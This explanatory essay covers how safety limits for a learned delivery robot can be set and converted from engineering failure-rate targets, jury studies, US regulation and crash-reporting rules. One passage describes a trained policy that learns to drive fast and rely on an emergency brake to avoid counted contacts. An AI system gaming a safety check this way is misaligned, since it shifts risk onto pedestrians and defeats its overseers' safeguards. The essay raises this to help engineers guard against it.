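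The magazine *Mother Jones* estimated in 1977 that Pinto fires had killed 500 to 900 people, whereas NHTSA had identified 27 deaths. The lower count doesn't make the car safe, and Ford recalled about 1.5 million vehicles in 1978. But the memo isn't evidence of how Ford decided where to put the Pinto's fuel tank. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* still repeated the popular version of the story in a law journal more than 20 years after the *Mother Jones* article.

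General Motors had a similar problem. In 1973 one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, also valued a death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. One juror complained, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." Viscusi calculates that at $7 million per death, moving the tank would have been worth about $77 per car, so GM should have moved it even by economists' standards. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether jurors would also have punished a company that valued lives properly.

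### Mock jurors and a correct analysis

In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi tested this in 2000 with almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system, at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per car. The company didn't make the change, people died, and a court awarded their families compensation. The participants then decided whether to add punitive damages.

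| Company's analysis | Value used per life | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85% | $1 million |
| Based on court awards | $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Based on NHTSA's method | $3 million | No lower | $10 million |

The change would have cost $4 million per life saved, so NHTSA's value of $3 million supported the company's decision. Yet this company faced the largest typical award. In a follow-up version, a staff engineer had done an analysis that the company never used, and 89% of participants favored punitive damages, with a median award of $3 million. Viscusi (2002) also found that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow model instructions for setting damages.

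These results may not show a taboo on pricing lives, since 85% of participants wanted to punish a company that hadn't priced anything. The company without an analysis thought the risk was small, while the others had estimated it and gone ahead, so participants may have punished them for knowing. That difference in knowledge can't explain the rise from $3.5 million to $10 million, because both of those companies had done an analysis. Viscusi suggests that participants started from the company's value for a life and chose a larger sum to send it a message. Real juries might also decide differently after hearing a defense lawyer and deliberating.

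Writing down a budget of 0.005 contacts per trip may not protect a company from a jury, because the document shows that the company expected to hit people. Complying with a regulator's limit offers better protection. In a case about a Ford seat-belt part, a Texas court overturned punitive damages because the part was consistent with those NHTSA had found acceptable.

Viscusi suspects that fear of lawsuits has discouraged carmakers from analyzing risks at all. GM told employees to avoid alarming words in safety reports, and Viscusi found no recent analyses of the faulty ignition switches that the company recalled in 2014. He acknowledges that nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits is the reason. If he is right, anger at explicit trade-offs leaves the public with less information about safety.

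### American laws that forbid and require weighing costs

The strictest American cap is the Delaney clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958. It prevents regulators from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk or large the benefit. In 1987 a federal appeals court refused to allow an exception for trivial risks under a parallel clause for color additives. One dye in the case, Orange No. 17, had an estimated lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 19 billion. If every American had faced that risk, the expected number of cancers would have been far below one.

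Congress has relaxed this cap when it became too burdensome. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed banning saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, which still covers food and color additives. The FDA relied on the clause in January 2025 to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes tumors in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using the dye.

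Two court decisions about industrial chemicals led to less absolute limits. In the 1980 benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down a rule by OSHA, the workplace safety agency, that would have cut workers' exposure from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had assumed that no exposure was safe. The lead opinion required it to show a significant risk first, and suggested that a 1-in-a-billion chance of death clearly wouldn't qualify but 1 in 1,000 might. The opinion didn't require OSHA to price the deaths. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court held that OSHA didn't have to weigh costs against benefits, because Congress had told it to protect workers as far as "feasible".

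In the 1987 vinyl chloride case, which concerned air pollution, a federal appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must first decide, without considering cost, what level of risk is acceptable. It could then consider cost when deciding how much further to go to provide an "ample margin of safety". The EPA responded in 1989 with an approach close to British ALARP. It treated a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person as the usual ceiling, while trying to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million.

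Other American rules require officials to consider costs. Since 1981, presidents have told agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations where the law allows, and the Department of Transportation publishes the dollar value it assigns to preventing a death. In 2015 the Supreme Court faulted the EPA for ignoring cost when it decided to regulate mercury from power plants. But in 2016 Congress changed the law so that the EPA judges whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost. A court had overturned most of an asbestos ban in 1991, partly because the agency hadn't weighed costs properly.

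Even agencies that put a dollar value on lives generally use that value to choose a limit. NHTSA calculates what a safety standard is worth, but carmakers then have to meet the standard rather than pay NHTSA for each death.

### Checking and enforcing a limit

A factory inspector can measure benzene in the air and compare the result with the limit. If the law only told the factory to balance risk against cost, the inspector would have to check the company's estimates of both. This is a good reason to prefer a cap to a company's own cost–benefit analysis, but not to a fee. The city would only need to count contacts to charge the delivery company for each one, as it would under a budget.

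Fees have a different weakness. They work only if the authorities set them high enough and companies can pay them. At the time of the ignition-switch recall, NHTSA could fine GM at most $35 million for failing to report the defect. GM had acknowledged 13 deaths, worth $118 million at the government's price per death. The administrator of GM's compensation fund later accepted 50 death claims, worth $455 million at the same price. A company can pay a fee that is too low and carry on, whereas a regulator can take a robot off the road for exceeding a limit.

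### When a cap beats a price

The economist Martin Weitzman identified another reason in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He considered a regulator who must set a price or a quantity before knowing how much compliance will cost. The regulated company learns the cost later and adjusts if it faces a price, but under a cap it has to deliver the same quantity whatever the cost.

Suppose the city expects that avoiding ten contacts a week would be best. At that point, the benefit of avoiding one more and the expected cost of doing so are both $1,000. The actual cost of avoiding each contact could turn out to be $200 higher or lower, with equal probability. The city can require ten avoided contacts or charge $1,000 for each contact that still happens.

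Let $b$ be the amount by which the benefit falls with each further contact avoided, $c$ the amount by which the cost rises, and $s$ the $200 surprise. If costs turn out high, the company facing a price avoids $s/c$ fewer contacts than planned, although the ideal reduction is only $s/(b+c)$. If $x$ is the gap between the actual and the ideal number, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(b+c)x^2$. The expected advantage of the price over the cap is therefore

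$$\frac{1}{2}(b+c)\left[\left(\frac{s}{b+c}\right)^2-\left(\frac{s}{c}-\frac{s}{b+c}\right)^2\right]=\frac{s^2(c-b)}{2c^2}$$

The cap is better when $b > c$, meaning the benefit of further safety falls faster than its cost rises. The table gives three examples.

| $b$ | $c$ | Ideal contacts avoided | Avoided under price | Avoided under cap | Weekly loss from price | Weekly loss from cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
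| $200 | $50 | 9.2 or 10.8 | 6 or 14 | 10 | $1,280 | $80 |
| $50 | $200 | 9.2 or 10.8 | 9 or 11 | 10 | $5 | $80 |
| $0 | $50 | 6 or 14 | 6 or 14 | 10 | $0 | $400 |

The first row describes harm that gets much worse beyond a certain level, such as injuries that overwhelm a small hospital. A price is dangerous for this kind of harm because high costs could leave the town with four more contacts a week than planned. Ordinary collisions are closer to the last row, because the tenth broken arm does about as much harm as the first. Weitzman's result therefore favors a price for most of the delivery robot's contacts. It supports caps mainly for harms with a threshold, or where the cost of extra safety stays nearly constant.

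### Whether the cap hides the trade-off

A nonzero cap still implies a price for harm, and Fiske and Tetlock would expect officials to keep quiet about it. In a simulation they describe, participants played drug regulators deciding whether to approve a medicine that would kill some patients but save more. When participants had to answer publicly for the decision, many tried to delay it or pass it to another agency, even though they knew a safer drug was very unlikely to turn up. No money was involved, so the taboo on pricing lives can't fully explain their behavior. People also avoid responsibility for deaths they can foresee, and a technical-looking limit set by a committee can help them avoid it.

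Supporters of caps have a better argument than concealment, which is that a limit expresses a duty to the people at risk, whereas a price treats harm as something a company may buy. Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) makes a related objection to treating safety as a commodity worth whatever people would pay for it. There is some evidence that a price can weaken a duty. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reported that when Israeli day-care centers introduced a small fine for parents who arrived late, late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. A much larger fine might have worked, but the parents seem to have treated this one as the price of a service.

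If the city has a duty to each pedestrian, it should cap the risk to each person, as HSE does, instead of the average risk per trip, as the usual cost budget does.

The city would still have to choose that limit, and should say what it gives up by making it stricter. If slower robots would deliver some patients' insulin late, the city must weigh one person's health against another's, and participants in Tetlock and colleagues' research respected a director who thought hard about a choice like that. If the robots mostly carry takeaway meals, the city would have to admit that it is accepting some injuries so that meals arrive sooner.

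## Converting engineering failure-rate targets into episode budgets

For decades, engineers have set numerical limits on dangerous failures in chemical plants, cars and aircraft. A city that doesn't know what budget to give its delivery robot could borrow one of these limits. Most of them are rates per hour of operation, whereas a cost budget applies to an episode, which here is one trip. Multiplying the hourly rate by the trip's length in hours gives a per-trip figure, but that figure often means something different from the original limit.

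### Targets per hour and per demand

The best-known general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers electrical and electronic systems that protect people and sets targets for *safety functions*, which are specific protective actions. The IEC's basic guide (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a worker lifts the cover by 5 mm, a switch must cut the motor's power and a brake must stop the blade within a second. Engineers set the required reliability of this function based on how badly the blade could injure someone and how often workers lift the cover. Here they choose the second of four *safety integrity levels* (SILs).

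| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function is in frequent or constant use | Chance of failing when needed, if that is at most once a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. Random hardware faults should defeat the protection less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour at level D, and less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour at levels B and C.

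Aviation has the strictest well-known target. Regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to have an average probability of at most 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. This limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, so the total for an aircraft can be higher.

### The European figure for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles includes a figure for deaths rather than failures. A footnote to Annex II suggests that manufacturers could consider a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation in March but did not change this footnote.

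The EU's small-series scheme lets a manufacturer register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. At the indicative rate, 1,500 vehicles each driving ten hours a day would kill about one person every two years.

The figure isn't a legal limit. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls it "merely one example" of how to use accident data. The manufacturer must show that its vehicle adds no risk compared with human-driven vehicles in a similar service, such as taxis for a robotaxi or trucks for a driverless truck. It may choose its own measure, including deaths per kilometer or per trip.

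Whether a limit is set per hour or per kilometer can matter a lot. A rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is two deaths per billion kilometers at an average of 50 km/h, and five at 20 km/h. A limit per hour therefore allows a slow shuttle to cause more deaths than a fast one over the same distance, because the slow one takes longer.

Ciuffo and colleagues also note that the figure describes a whole transport system and doesn't fit any particular vehicle or road. It includes deaths caused by careless drivers, although the regulation calls for manufacturers to consider how competent and careful drivers perform. They suggest that manufacturers could allow for this by choosing a more ambitious target, and could tighten it over time because the public tolerates crashes by driverless vehicles less than ordinary ones. They accept expert judgment where good data don't exist. A resident who had read only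 the footnote therefore wouldn't know which target a given manufacturer had used.

For automated parking, the March amendment adds a stricter rule that the vehicle must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path, at speeds of up to 30 km/h. Approval authorities test this in a set of scenarios, such as a small object behind a curve on a ramp. The manufacturer still has to estimate the remaining risk in situations that no test covers, and the indicative figure is meant for that estimate.

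### From an hourly rate to a trip

Let $\lambda$ be the average number of events per hour and $T$ the length of a trip in hours. The expected number of events per trip is

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \lambda T$$

To find the chance of at least one event, divide the trip into $n$ short intervals, each with a probability of $\lambda T/n$. If the intervals are independent, the chance that nothing happens in any of them is

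$$\Pr(N=0) = \Bigl(1-\frac{\lambda T}{n}\Bigr)^n \;\to\; e^{-\lambda T} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr(N \ge 1) = 1-e^{-\lambda T}$$

as the intervals get shorter. For rare events the two formulas give almost the same answer. At 10⁻⁷ events per hour, both give 5 × 10⁻⁸ for a half-hour trip. At two events per hour, the expected number is one per trip, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, because some trips have several. If events come in clusters, the first formula still holds and the second gives too high a probability.

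| Target | What it counts | Limit per hour | Limit per half-hour trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 2 | Dangerous failures of one safety function | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | Dangerous failures of one safety function | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| ISO 26262, level D | Random hardware faults that defeat one protection | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Aviation | One type of catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| EU footnote | Deaths | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

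The EU regulation covers cars, buses and trucks, so it wouldn't apply to a delivery robot on the pavement, but a city could still borrow the figure. If one contact in 1,000 is fatal, a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per trip allows 5 × 10⁻⁵ contacts per trip, or one contact in 20,000 trips. That is a hundredth of Steady's rate and a twentieth of Slow's. If only one contact in 10,000 is fatal, as in the earlier examples, the limit rises to one contact in 2,000 trips, and Slow's rate is still twice the limit.

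But a town's fleet running Slow, at one death every ten years, was broadly acceptable by HSE's figures. The EU figure allows the same fleet only one death every 20 years. The two standards differ because HSE divides deaths by the number of people exposed, while the EU divides them by hours driven. If the town were twice the size but had the same number of trips, each resident's risk would halve and the rate per hour would stay the same. A city that adopts either figure is therefore also choosing whether risk per resident or deaths per hour driven matters more.

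Converting a per-demand target also requires knowing how often the demand arises. Suppose the robot has a circuit that cuts off an overheating battery, the battery overheats once in two years, and the circuit fails one time in 100. Each robot averages 0.005 uncontrolled battery failures a year. At 6,000 trips a year, that is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per trip. But a policy that accelerates harder might overheat the battery twice as often, which would double the risk per trip even though the circuit was just as reliable.

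### Discounting can hide most of the harm

The arithmetic assumes that the training algorithm counts every contact equally. Many algorithms discount later costs, so if engineers enter an undiscounted count as the budget, it can be wrong by a large factor.

A robot that acts once a second takes 1,800 steps in a half-hour trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on those steps add up to about 100. If a contact is equally likely at every step, the discounted cost is 100/1,800, or about an eighteenth, of the real count. A robot trained to a discounted budget of 5 × 10⁻⁵ could therefore have 9 × 10⁻⁴ contacts per trip and still comply. If it acted ten times a second with the same discount factor, the discounted cost would understate the real count by a factor of about 180.

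Dividing the budget by 18 fixes this only if contacts are spread evenly over the trip. A contact after 25 minutes has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so a robot that drove through town without any contact and then hit the customer on every trip would be well within the corrected budget.

The safest remedy is to leave the cost undiscounted, as Roy and colleagues did during training. A discount factor much closer to 1 also works reasonably well. At 0.9999, the discounted cost understates the number of contacts by about 8% if they are evenly spread.

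### Training on different streets

An hourly target is an average over the conditions in which the system will work, but engineers often train on a different mix. They may include more crowds than the robot will usually meet, because it has the most to learn in crowds.

Suppose a robot spends 10% of its working time and half of its training on crowded streets, where its contact rate is ten times the rate elsewhere. If its average contact rate in training exactly meets the budget, its average in service will be about a third of the budget. The robot would be safer than the city required, but its deliveries would be slower. If only 1% of training takes place in crowds, the average in service will be 74% over the budget.

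Engineers can correct for this by weighting the cost. In the first case, they would multiply costs in crowds by 0.2 and costs elsewhere by 1.8 to restore the real proportions. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a similar method for approving vehicles, in which the manufacturer simulates many scenarios and weights the results by how often each occurs on real roads. They warn that crash and driving data are hard to break down by the conditions a particular vehicle will face. Weighting also leaves out any situation that nobody thought of.

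A vehicle can meet an average risk target and still be dangerous in some situations. In a later addendum to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) quote a requirement that manufacturers meet two kinds of target. The vehicle must not increase risk overall compared with human driving, and it must not increase risk in any safety-relevant scenario. Being much safer than people on straight roads would not make up for being worse at crossings. A CMDP can include this rule by giving each scenario its own budget.

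### One target for many parts

Regulators derived the aviation figure of one in a billion from a historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems, as opposed to pilots or weather, caused about a tenth of these accidents, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The regulators then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of that limit, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

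A city that copied aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure as its robot's total budget would require a failure rate 100 times lower than the one regulators chose for all of an airliner's systems combined.

The learned policy's budget should include only the part of the vehicle's allowance that other failures don't use. If worn brakes, broken wheels and battery fires already account for 4 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a total allowance of 10⁻⁷ leaves 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the policy. The robot's budget then falls from 5 × 10⁻⁵ contacts per trip to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

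Hardware engineers routinely add the hourly failure rates of all the components in a safety function, and the sum has to stay below the limit for the function's SIL (Schneider Electric, *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*). A sensor at 2 × 10⁻⁸, a controller at 3 × 10⁻⁸ and a brake at 4 × 10⁻⁸ add up to 9 × 10⁻⁸, which is just within the range for SIL 3.

Sometimes engineers can multiply failure rates instead. If the robot misses a pedestrian only when its camera and radar both fail to detect them, and each fails independently in one encounter in 1,000, then both should fail in one encounter in a million. Ciuffo and colleagues accept this kind of argument for driverless vehicles if the manufacturer can show that the failures are sufficiently independent.

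Independence is hard to achieve. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, where each sensor misses 9% of pedestrians, and that each misses only one in 10,000 in clear weather. Each sensor still fails in about one encounter in 1,000 overall, but both fail together in about one in 12,000, which is 81 times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates. A learned policy makes the problem worse because a single neural network may combine both sensors' data in a way that nobody can separate into independent parts.

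### Deaths, contacts and dangerous failures

The robot's budget of 5 × 10⁻⁵ assumes that one contact in 1,000 is fatal. If one in 10,000 is fatal, the budget is ten times as large. A city would need accident data to choose between these rates, but Ciuffo and colleagues note that crash databases record severity in different ways and contain few of the most severe events.

The policy can also change the share of contacts that are fatal. One robot might meet the budget of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with gentle bumps, one in 1,000 of which kills someone. A second robot avoids half of those contacts by driving faster through gaps, but one in 100 of its remaining contacts is fatal. The second robot does better on the contact budget but kills five times as many people. Engineers can avoid this by making the cost of a contact depend on its speed, so that the cost approximates the chance of death. They then have to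 decide how to count injuries, which is part of defining a safety event.

SILs already take severity into account. Engineers would choose a lower level for the blade if it could only bruise a hand than if it could cut one off. A budget that multiplied the SIL's failure rate by the chance of a serious injury would therefore count severity twice, making it looser than the engineers intended in the original risk assessment.

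### Random and systematic failures

All these problems have at least partial solutions. A deeper problem is that the hardware figures in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 were never meant to cover the main way learned systems cause harm.

The ILO Encyclopaedia distinguishes random hardware faults, such as those caused by wear, from *systematic faults*, which are mistakes in a system's specification or design. A relay that sticks after years of use has a random fault, while a program that steers the wrong way for one combination of inputs has a systematic fault, and every copy of the program has the same fault.

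Engineers can estimate how often relays stick by testing many of them, but they can't treat software the same way because it doesn't wear out. An IEC text from 2005, reproduced in Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, states that engineers can generally show they have met the numerical targets only for random hardware failures. For software, they follow methods, such as design reviews and testing, that become more rigorous at higher SILs, and assessors judge whether those methods were good enough. "SIL 3 software" therefore means software developed by methods suitable for SIL 3, and its failure rate may not have been measured.

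The car standard makes the same division. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, explains that engineers leave out systematic failures when they calculate hardware failure metrics.

Hardware failure-rate targets and episode cost budgets cover almost entirely different accidents. A learned policy's mistakes are systematic and can happen when no component has failed. If the delivery robot has learned to treat a person with a white cane as a lamp post, it could hit someone on one trip in 200 even though its sensors, processor and motors all meet the strictest hardware target. Most simulators don't include hardware faults such as sticking relays, so meeting a cost budget in simulation is not evidence that the hardware is reliable.

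A systematic fault can still have a meaningful failure rate because the situations that trigger it arrive unpredictably, as Bev Littlewood and other software reliability researchers have long pointed out. If the robot meets somebody with a white cane on one trip in 1,000 and always hits them, this fault alone gives it a contact rate of 0.001 per trip. A cost budget limits this kind of rate. The valid objections to using a rate are that it changes when the robot moves to a street near a school for the blind, and that a very low rate is hard to demonstrate by testing.

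The EU figure is a better source for a budget than a SIL because it counts deaths whatever their cause, including those caused by a driving system's bad decisions as well as its broken parts. Converting the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ into an episode budget gives the same number, but applies it to failures that the standard's engineers had decided not to measure.

### New standards for AI in safety systems

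Standards bodies have begun to address learned systems directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three situations: AI carries out part of a safety function, a conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls, or engineers use AI to design a safety function. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements.

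TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. They can't identify such methods for class III. A small, fixed decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might belong in class I. A large neural network that steers a robot would be in class II at best.

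These classes are entering the main standard, IEC 61508. The 2025 draft of its third edition, which the British standards body BSI released for comment, applies to class I. It applies to class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned series that builds on TR 5469. The third part of that series, which gives examples of how to apply it, was still a committee draft in April 2026. IEC's list of changes for the new edition also includes a clearer distinction between the SIL a function needs and the "systematic capability" a component has achieved, which is a judgment about how the component was made, not a failure rate.

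ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers AI in road vehicles and includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. Manufacturers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI, check the training data, and give a reasoned argument that the result is safe enough. This is close to a safety case. None of these documents seems to include a general table of failure rates for learned components, so engineers who want such rates still have to derive them from a target for the whole system.

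### A conventional guard around a learned policy

Engineers can avoid part of the mismatch by using the second arrangement in TR 5469, which puts a conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment. The delivery robot could have a laser scanner wired to an emergency brake, with no learned software in between. Engineers could then develop the brake to a SIL in the usual way.

The budget and the engineering target now apply to different parts of the robot, and they multiply. Suppose Steady would hit someone on one trip in 200 if it had no guard, and that the guard fails to prevent one in 100 of those contacts. The robot then has

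$$0.005 \times 0.01 = 5 \times 10^{-5}$$

contacts per trip, which meets the limit derived from the EU figure. Nobody had to train a policy to avoid contacts on all but one trip in 20,000.

The one in 100 has to include cases where the guard fails even though its hardware works. A working scanner can miss someone who steps out from behind a parked car, and a working brake can't stop a robot on ice. The learned policy may also start to depend on the guard. If training counts only actual contacts as costs, the policy can earn more reward by driving fast and letting the brake intervene, and the 0.005 will rise. Engineers should therefore count every emergency stop as a cost and give these stops a separate budget.

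## What counts as a safety event

The delivery robot's budget of 0.005 contacts per trip has no clear meaning until someone defines a contact. Suppose the robot chooses an action ten times a second and presses against a pedestrian for four seconds. A city that counts events would record 1 contact, while training software that adds 1 for every unsafe step would record 40.

### Events or unsafe steps

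Steady averages 0.005 events per trip, or 0.2 unsafe steps if each contact lasts four seconds. A company that mistook the city's 0.005 for a limit on unsafe steps could have only one such contact in 8,000 trips, which none of the four policies achieves. But a budget of 0.2 unsafe steps per trip would allow a robot to bump someone for a tenth of a second on every fifth trip, twice as often as Reckless hits people.

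The number of steps also depends on how often the software makes the robot act. At 20 times a second, the same four-second contact counts as 80 steps. Engineers can avoid this by recording seconds of contact instead of steps.

Event counts need a rule for when one event ends and the next begins, such as treating repeated bumps to the same person within ten seconds as one contact. They also leave out whatever happens after the first contact. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. An event count would be the same if the car had not dragged the pedestrian.

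A city could set two budgets per trip, such as 0.005 contacts and 0.02 seconds of contact. Steady would just meet both. A robot that bumped people briefly but often would exceed the budget for contacts, and one that pinned people against walls would exceed the budget for contact time.

Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but Ray and colleagues trained their robots on a combined cost, which by default is 1 for any step with one or more unsafe interactions. A budget of 25 could therefore allow 25 steps in a hazard zone, 25 touching a fragile vase, or 25 doing both at once. In the easier version of the Goal task, hitting a vase adds nothing to the cost, because the designers left vases out of that task's cost function. A reader who saw only the 25 couldn't tell which harms it covered, but a separate budget for each harm would make this clear.

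Ray and colleagues assume that equal total costs typically mean equal risk. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that totals hide severity. They compare two paths of a simulated robot with similar total costs. On one path the robot spends eight steps in a row in a forbidden zone, and on the other it never spends more than three. They consider one long violation more harmful than a few short ones, and propose a metric that separates them:

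1. Find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each training episode.
2. Divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Keep the highest result from each batch of episodes.
4. Average these over a period of training.

In a 50-step episode, a run of eight steps would score 0.16 and a run of three would score 0.06. The metric describes behavior during training, but a city could similarly limit the longest contact on each trip.

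Duration is only a rough guide to severity, though. A robot that hits someone at full speed and bounces off would score lower than one that rests gently against someone's leg. The score also tends to rise with the number of episodes in a batch, because only the worst episode counts. In Eckel and colleagues' simplest tasks, two of the five algorithms collected ten episodes per round of training and the other three collected one, which may have made the first two look worse.

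### California's disengagement reports

Companies testing self-driving cars have few collisions, so California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also made them report *disengagements*, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. For cars with a test driver, the California Code of Regulations limited the term to cases where the technology had failed or safe operation required the driver to take over immediately.

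The second situation is a matter of judgment, because nobody sees what the car would have done if the driver had waited. In its first report, which covered the period to November 2015, Google wrote that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 341 disengagements, including 69 where safety required the driver to take over. Google simulated those 69 and concluded that 13 would have ended in a collision. The number of safety events in the same driving could therefore be 13, 69, 341 or many thousands, depending on the definition.

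In 2018, Apple changed its reading of the rule and went from reporting almost every takeover to reporting only "important" ones that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. The average distance between its reported disengagements rose from about a mile or less to about 2,000 miles, and better software can't plausibly explain most of that increase.

Even the regulator, the California DMV, described its old rule more broadly than the rule's text does. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new regulations says the old rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

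Journalists often ranked companies by miles per disengagement, which made these differences look like differences in safety. A company could also improve its figure by testing on empty highways, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the testing more dangerous. And the reports covered only cars with testing permits. Waymo's commercial robotaxis drove 61.5 million miles in California under the company's deployment permit between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and the statistic included none of those miles.

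On April 28, 2026, the DMV abolished disengagement reports, which it said had not provided meaningful safety insights. Companies must now report three narrower kinds of event.

| Event | What counts | Which permits |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until a person retrieves or drives it | Testing and deployment |
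| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |

Under either kind of permit, they must also report total miles and all crashes that meet the federal criteria. With the immobilization reports, the DMV no longer has to rely on social media and the news to learn about stranded robotaxis.

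The new definitions leave less to judgment, but they also have gaps. The braking rule excludes slow residential streets, where children are most likely to run into the road. The definition of a system failure may also miss the typical mistakes of learned systems. If every component works but the policy misjudges a cyclist and the test driver steps in, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old rule covered that case because it included takeovers that were necessary for safety.

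### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, the US regulator NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and makes two other cars collide.

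Companies must report a crash within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle in the crash strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". The last criterion is closest to the delivery robot's contacts, since it applies even if the person is unhurt.

The 2025 version added a threshold for minor crashes. A company now has to report one within the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. If another car rolls into a waiting robotaxi and leaves a $600 dent, the company no longer has to report it, but it would if the robotaxi had rolled into the other car. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's request to continue the program for three years, says the threshold was meant to filter out many cases where another vehicle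 hit a stationary one. A drop in reported crashes after June 2025 might therefore come from the new threshold rather than better driving.

Insurers, state agencies and consumer groups were among those who commented on the program in 2026. Some commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage, near misses or independent verification, but it refused. It described the program as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a way to compare companies. Calculating a crash rate therefore requires mileage data from another source.

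Counting crashes takes work, because companies update their reports and, under earlier versions of the reporting rules, several companies often reported the same crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) started with 3,773 reports on automated vehicles and had 2,450 crashes left after removing duplicates and cases that didn't qualify.

### Near misses

California's hard-braking reports are a rough count of near misses. Traffic researchers have more precise measures, and the two best known are times. *Time to collision* is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction:

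$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap between them}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

If the delivery robot moves at 1.5 m/s towards a pedestrian three meters away who is walking towards it at 1 m/s, the time to collision is 3/2.5 = 1.2 seconds. *Post-encroachment time*, which applies to crossing paths, is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. If the robot crosses a pedestrian's path 0.8 seconds after the pedestrian has passed, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds, even though the two were never on course to collide.

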